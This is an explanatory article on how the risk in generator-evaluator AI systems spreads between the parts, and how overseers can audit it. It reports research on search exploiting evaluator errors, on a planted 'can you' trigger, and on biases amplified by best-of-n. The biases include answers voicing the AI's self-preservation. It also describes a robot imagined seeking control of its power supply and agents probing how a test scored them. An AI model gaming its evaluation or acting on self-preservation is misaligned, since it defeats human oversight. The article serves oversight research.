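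| Part | Original system | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 100 | 16 |
| First evaluator | 5 | 0.8 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | none | about 0.8 |
| Second evaluator | none | 0.8 |
| Large judge, averaged over all questions | none | 0.4 |
| Total per question | 105 | about 19 |

The judge uses 300 of its 500 daily checks on winning answers that look unfamiliar or that the two evaluators disagree about. If it rejects one, the system passes the question to a person. The other 200 checks cover 100 randomly chosen questions. For each, the judge scores both the winning answer and the first answer generated, without being told which is which. These random checks can catch errors that both evaluators make, unless the judge makes them too, so people recheck a sample of its verdicts.

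After a week, the random checks cover 700 questions, enough to measure the evaluators' benefit to within about 4 percentage points. If winners are no longer better than first answers, the operator can set *n* to 1, which removes the evaluators from the decision until someone finds the cause.

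## Deciding whether the risk sits in one place or several

The plan for the example system focuses on the evaluator and how many answers it chooses from, which makes sense if most of the risk is in the evaluator. Some researchers want AI systems to concentrate the risk in one part like this, so that people could inspect and correct it. Others expect a strong search to find whatever that part gets wrong. Recent experiments suggest that even a sound evaluator may select bad behaviour because of the answers the generator gives it.

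### The case for one inspectable part

The example system's evaluator is a twentieth of the generator's size, and it outputs a single number. The developer can freeze it, keep old versions, test a new version on saved answers and install it without retraining the generator. Fixing the evaluator would be enough to fix the system if the scores alone determined what the system does.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to future AI systems that search inside their own networks. The proposal, called "Just Retarget the Search", makes two assumptions. One is that training will produce a general search process that can pursue many different goals. The other is that the network will represent ideas such as "what the user intends" in a form people can locate. With good enough tools for reading networks, developers would then:

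1. find the network's internal concept for the goal they want;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search so that it pursues that concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, in which training leaves a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Wentworth argues that many safety proposals only move this problem from one component to another. Developers would still have to choose the right goal, and they would probably have to repeat the rewiring throughout training. Wentworth also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

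Yann LeCun's proposed 2022 design builds in the separation from the start. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) reproduces the relevant passages. An "intrinsic cost" module outputs one number for the agent's current discomfort, and the agent plans to keep that number low over time. The number might rise with physical damage or a low battery and fall when people nearby are happy. A separate critic learns to predict future costs, much as a value model predicts the outcome of a game. LeCun wanted the cost module to be "immutable and not subject to learning" to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting.

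Both proposals are arguments about systems that nobody had built, and neither includes an experiment. They appeal to an overseer because a goal in one known place is easier to check than one spread across billions of parameters.

### The case that search turns the evaluator into a target

The main objection is that a search for high scores favors any plan the evaluator rates highly, including bad plans that it overrates. This seldom matters with a handful of ordinary plans. But a search over a vast range of plans needs an evaluator that is right about all the plans the search can reach, including ones that no person would have thought of. Developers then put effort into a generator that gets better at finding the evaluator's errors, and more effort into an evaluator that can still rate the generator's plans correctly.

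The objection is to building an agent whose only aim is a high rating. People who make it would rather build agents that pursue the goal itself and try to avoid mistakes in their own judgment. They still accept some uses of scores. Someone who views three flats and rents the one they like best is using a rating, but is not searching for a flat they would overrate.

One reply is that an evaluator could check the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and developers could keep updating the evaluator. Another is that pursuing a goal directly does not remove the problem. Suppose an AI system tries to cure a disease, but its concept of a cure includes hiding the symptoms. A wide search will find ingenious ways to hide symptoms, and the system will count them as cures. The error is then in the system's own concept of the goal, where people are less likely to look for it than in a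 separate evaluator. The second reply seems right about oversight, but it gives no reason to think that a wide search would fail to find plans that exploit a separate evaluator's errors.

Byrnes works through the problem for LeCun's design. LeCun's paper describes the agent's social motives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how a developer might build them:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain.
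2. A network learns to predict a weighted total of these ratings.
3. The developer freezes the network and places it in the cost module.

The frozen network must then score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must predict scores for plans unlike any the agent has tried. Machine-learning models often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the agent is more likely to find those failures because it searches for the plans with the best predicted scores. It might discover that films of happy people improve its score, then adjust the textures in its own films until the network scores them better than any real scene. Freezing the network prevents the agent from changing the scoring rule, but the agent can still change the network's inputs.

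Byrnes also describes a danger that comes from combining an accurate cost term with a strong planner. A term that penalises a low battery is harmless in a robot that can only walk to its charger. A much more capable planner might work out that people could refuse to recharge the robot, and try to gain control over its power supply. An audit of the cost module alone would not reveal this danger, because the term may measure the battery perfectly. Byrnes supports these points with imagined cases rather than experiments, and acknowledges that LeCun may have had a different design in mind.

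### How much of the judgment the evaluator holds

Both positions give the evaluator a dominant role. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments on Wentworth's post. No system can compare every possible plan. Shah argued that if a system compares ten plans, or even a million, producing those plans may matter more than comparing them.

By a rough calculation, it would take about 3,322 yes-or-no choices (bits) to tell apart the 10<sup>1000</sup> possible 200-token answers mentioned earlier. An evaluator that picks one of a million candidates supplies at most 20 bits, or 0.6% of the total, and the generator supplies the rest. That percentage does not measure the evaluator's importance, because most of the generator's bits go to grammar and staying on topic, while the evaluator's may include the choice between a safe answer and a harmful one. But the evaluator can only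 choose among answers that the generator is reasonably likely to write.

Shah also doubted that developers could change a system's goal without changing the rest of its search. Efficient search methods use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which options to explore first, and those heuristics may suit only the old goal. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment instead. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. Another commenter gave a counterexample from chess. If someone changed Stockfish's goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, neither its methods for judging who is winning nor its tables of solved endgames would help.

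Wentworth and Shah came closer to agreeing during the discussion. Wentworth explained that only the outermost search would need a new goal, since the smaller searches it starts would then serve that goal too. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. Byrnes, commenting on the same post, thought the approach would also suit systems in which people had deliberately designed the search. Byrnes also listed several unsolved problems, including which concepts to value and how to apply them to new kinds of plan.

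In the Leela experiments described earlier, replacing the policy hardly changed the results once the search was large. This does not settle the question in Wentworth's favour, because both policies came from a network trained to win and the test puzzles were about winning. The experiments did not test whether a generator trained for one goal would propose good candidates for another. A language-model developer faces this question after adding an evaluator that rewards honesty to a generator trained to please its users.

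### When a sound evaluator selects a bias

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the evaluator does not hold all the judgment. They trained a generator whose better answers also contained an unwanted feature, then measured how often that feature appeared in the answers evaluators chose.

The feature was frequent use of the word "AI", whatever the question. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of answer written by GPT-4.1-mini. One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI. The other never mentioned AI and told the user to do something harmful. They also trained the model to behave this way mainly when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". The model used the word "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with that phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

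The generator wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The evaluator learned from the best and worst answers to each prompt. In 41.21% of these pairs, only the better answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the worse one did.

GPT-4.1 did not favour the word "AI" itself. When Hahm and colleagues showed it pairs of answers that differed only in that word, it chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. Twenty people judged a sample of the generator's answers, and their choices followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1's rankings. In 36.05% of their choices, only the best answer contained the word, and in 1.31% only the worst one did. The labels were reasonable, but they recorded which answer was better and not why, so the trained evaluator learned to reward the word itself. It gave the version with "AI" the higher score in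 76.9% of matched pairs.

Best-of-16 with this evaluator raised the share of answers containing the word from 20% to 60%. Prompts with the trigger phrase cannot explain most of that increase, because the phrase appears in about 20% of the prompts in the dataset that supplied the test questions. Even if all of those prompts had produced answers with the word, they would account for only about 20 of the 60 percentage points.

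#### Evaluators that disliked the bias

An overseer could still blame the evaluator, since it had learned a preference for the word "AI". Hahm and colleagues therefore repeated the search with four public reward models unconnected to their generator. In matched pairs, all four scored answers without the word higher. Yet when they selected from the generator's own answers, the share of selected answers containing "AI" rose as the number of candidates grew.

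A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator measures quality correctly and subtracts a penalty *c* from any answer that contains the word. Suppose also that this generator's answers with the word are better by *g* on average, with the same spread of quality in both groups. The average difference in score is then

$$\text{advantage of answers with the word} = g - c$$

If *g* is larger than *c*, selection favours the word even though the evaluator penalises it. With invented values of *g* = 1, *c* = 0.3 and a quality spread of 1, a word that appears in 20% of a generator's answers will appear in about 44% of its best-of-16 winners.

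The matched-pair test compares answers of equal quality, so it measures only *c* and can't detect *g*, which is a property of the generator. The test is useful for finding the evaluator's own preferences, but finding none is not enough to predict what the evaluator will select.

Further experiments varied the generator while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, including training a new evaluator each time.

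| Generator | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the word are much better, mainly after "can you" | 20% | 60% |
| Answers with the word are much better, for all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Answers with the word are slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Both kinds of answer are about equally good | low | no increase |

The last two rows are the most useful to an overseer. Even a small difference in quality tripled the rate, and with no difference the effect disappeared. The link between the word and quality therefore caused the effect, and the hidden trigger was unnecessary.

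Hahm and colleagues also tested biases other than the original harmless word. They trained generators whose better answers promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, argued for sexism, populism or militarism, or expressed goals such as the AI's own preservation. Best-of-*n* increased all nine biases. It also increased the original bias on prompts from three other datasets.

#### What happened when they tried to fix it

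Hahm and colleagues tested three published designs for making reward models less sensitive to irrelevant features. The bias still increased with all three in best-of-*n*. When they used the reward models to train the generator, one design produced answers that beat the original generator's in more than 90% of comparisons, but every answer contained the word. With the other two designs, at most 59% and 67% of answers contained the word, but the trained generators won only 64% and 70% of comparisons.

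This trade-off follows from how the generator was built. It rarely wrote a good answer without the word, so no way of choosing among its answers could reliably return one. Fixing this requires changing the generator, for example by training it on good answers that lack the bias.

They also tried collecting new labels during training. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked answers from the best generator so far, and they trained a new evaluator on the old and new rankings together. By the fifth round, this had slowed both the growth of the bias and the improvement in quality. Both answers contained the word in 64.52% of the training pairs by then, up from 3.12% at the start. Comparing two answers with the same bias gives the evaluator no evidence about whether the bias is good or bad.

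Detecting the problem was easier than fixing it, though still unreliable. For each prompt, Hahm and colleagues generated 512 answers and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters in a language model's internal activations. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased generator and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test can help find an unknown trigger. However, its false positive rate in identifying individual prompts with the trigger was 56%.

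An overseer who already suspects a particular bias can use a simpler test and compare how often the bias appears in first answers and in winners. With 500 questions, a rise from 20% to 60% is far too large to be chance. For the example system, this test would need no new answers, because the developer already saves the candidates.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers deliberately built an extreme link between bias and quality. Most of the alternatives to a biased answer were harmful, so an evaluator that chose the biased one was often right. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such links, though weak ones seem plausible. For example, a generator might learn its most careful answers and a particular political slant from the same source. The third row of the table suggests that a weak link can be enough.

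### Training on what the search selects

Selection alone took the bias to 60%. When Hahm and colleagues instead trained the generator, using the evaluator's scores or the preference pairs directly, the bias reached 100%. The generator was then biased even without search, so removing the evaluator would no longer have helped. In the Gomoku experiment described earlier, the network likewise kept part of a useful skill after the researchers switched off the guidance that had taught it.

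Wei and colleagues describe systems that save the best reasoning found by a search and use it to train the generator, the reward model or both. Repeating this can amount to a much larger search than the developer intended. As explained earlier, the winner of best-of-*n* lies at or below position *u* in the score order with probability $u^n$. Suppose the generator learns to reproduce the winners exactly, and the developer then runs best-of-*n* again with the same evaluator. The new winner lies at or below *u* with probability

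$$(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$$

Training a generator on best-of-$n$ winners and then picking the best of $n$ new answers is the same as best-of-$n^2$ with the original generator. After three rounds of training on best-of-16 winners, a single answer from the generator is as strongly selected as the best of 4,096 answers from the original.

In the earlier example where all the answers in the top 1% of scores are bad, best-of-16 returns a good answer 85.1% of the time. If the developer trains the generator on those winners and keeps *n* at 16, the figure falls to $0.99^{256} - 0.5^{256}$, or 7.6%. The measurement that justified setting *n* to 16 therefore no longer applies after training.

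Real training doesn't reproduce the winners exactly, so the effect will usually be weaker than this. Developers can also check winners against an answer key before training on them, which removes many of the evaluator's mistakes. When they can't, they should remeasure the best *n* after every round.

A biased evaluator can also pass its bias to a different generator. Hahm and colleagues trained evaluators on the biased pairs, then used them to train two generators that had never learned the link between the word and quality. When answer quality peaked, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model. The second increase is small, and chance may explain part of it. Both final shares are far below the 100% reached when the generator had also learned the link, which suggests that the two faults reinforce each other.

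### Evaluators that share weights with the generator

Freezing an evaluator makes it easier to audit, but can make it less useful as the generator changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, tested this with an agent that answers questions by looking up documents, where one set of weights serves as both generator and evaluator. Training works as follows:

1. The agent looks up documents in several steps and gives a final answer.
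2. After each step, the same model writes a trial answer using only what the agent has found so far.
3. A fixed formula compares each trial answer with the known correct answer.
4. The agent earns a reward for each step that improved the trial answer, and another for the final answer.
5. The model also earns a reward for the quality of each trial answer, so it improves in both roles.

The reward for step *t* is

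$$r_t = \alpha(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the score of the trial answer after that step and α sets how much these rewards count. If the scores go from 0 to 0.2 to 0.7 and α is 0.5, the two steps earn 0.1 and 0.25.

The table compares this method with versions in which a frozen model wrote the trial answers. The numbers are F1 scores on three sets of questions that require several facts. F1 measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

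| Evaluator used in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares weights and trains with the agent | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |
| Frozen Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 57.65 | 57.93 | 27.88 |
| Frozen Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 57.11 | 58.51 | 28.05 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | 57.38 | 58.82 | 28.24 |
| None (reward for the final answer only) | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, every frozen evaluator gave worse results than having no evaluator. A larger evaluator did not solve this, since GPT-4o did no better on HotpotQA than a model the same size as the agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between a fixed evaluator and an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. The evidence from 2WikiMultihopQA is weaker, because the shared model scored only 58.14 there in the paper's main results, below the two larger frozen evaluators.

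The setup that gives the better results is also harder to oversee. Every training update can change the evaluator, so an audit covers only the version tested. The finished agent answers questions without running the evaluator, so an overseer who inspects the deployed system will find no separate part to audit, even though the evaluator's influence remains in the agent's weights.

The known answers limit how far this evaluator can go wrong, because it is graded by the formula and never grades its own work. In tasks without an answer key, a model that both writes and grades answers could become more confident in its own mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generator is right half the time and an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers. If the evaluator also accepts 10% of wrong answers, 90% of the accepted answers are right. If shared weights lead it to accept half of the wrong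 answers, only 64% are. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a case.

A generator and an evaluator can make the same errors even when their weights are separate. The "love" and "freedom" experiments showed that evaluators inherit preferences from their base models, and a generator with the same base model may have the same preferences. KataGo is a stronger case because its policy and value outputs share part of a network, and the error that made it lose ring-shaped groups appeared in that part.

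### Generators that act on their own evaluation

A generator that can act on its surroundings may also direct its effort at the evaluation instead of the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the research organisation METR, describes agents that mainly tried to learn how a test was scoring them.

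### Finding where the risk sits in a particular system

An overseer can locate the risk in a system by answering four questions. Does the evaluator stay fixed or train along with the generator? Do the two share weights or a base model? Can the generator do anything besides produce text for scoring? Does anyone train on the winning answers?

In the example system, the evaluator is frozen and has separate weights, the generator only writes answers, and nobody trains on the winning answers. An overseer learns the most from auditing the evaluator in this arrangement, although a bias in the generator that is linked to quality could still get through. If the developer starts training the generator on each month's winners, the same audit covers much less of the risk.

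Each pair of rows in the table answers one of the questions, so four rows apply to any system. "Experiment" means researchers have measured the effect in at least one system, which may be a game program or a small model. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning.

| Condition | Where the risk sits | Audit that covers it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | In its fixed errors, and in a growing mismatch if the generator changes | Search against the evaluator, and repeat this whenever the generator changes | Experiment: KataGo, Zhang and colleagues |
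| Co-trained evaluator | In both models and in the labels that train them | Test every released version against a reference judge that takes no part in training | Experiment for the benefit of co-training; argument for the two models drifting together |
| Separate weights | In the evaluator's errors, and in any bias that accompanies the generator's better answers | Compare how often each suspected bias appears in first answers and in winners | Experiment: Hahm and colleagues |
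| Shared weights or base model | In errors common to both roles | Use a reference judge with a different base model, and examine the whole network | Experiment for shared errors in KataGo and inherited preferences; argument for language models that grade themselves |
| Passive generator | In overrated answers that it produces by chance | Have a reference judge score winners at the deployed number of candidates | Experiment: best-of-*n* tests |
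| Acting generator | Also in the scoring software and in what the generator can read or change | Review its permissions, keep scoring out of its reach and test the whole system | Experiment for research agents with self-reported scores; argument for the completeness of any such review |
| Outputs not used for training | In the answers returned while the evaluator is in use | Compare winners with first answers, and switch the evaluator off if winners are no better | Argument: the weights do not change |
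| Outputs trained on | In the generator's weights, even after the evaluator is gone | Compare the generator before and after training, each with and without the search | Experiment for lasting effects: Gomoku, Hahm and colleagues; argument for the growth over repeated rounds |
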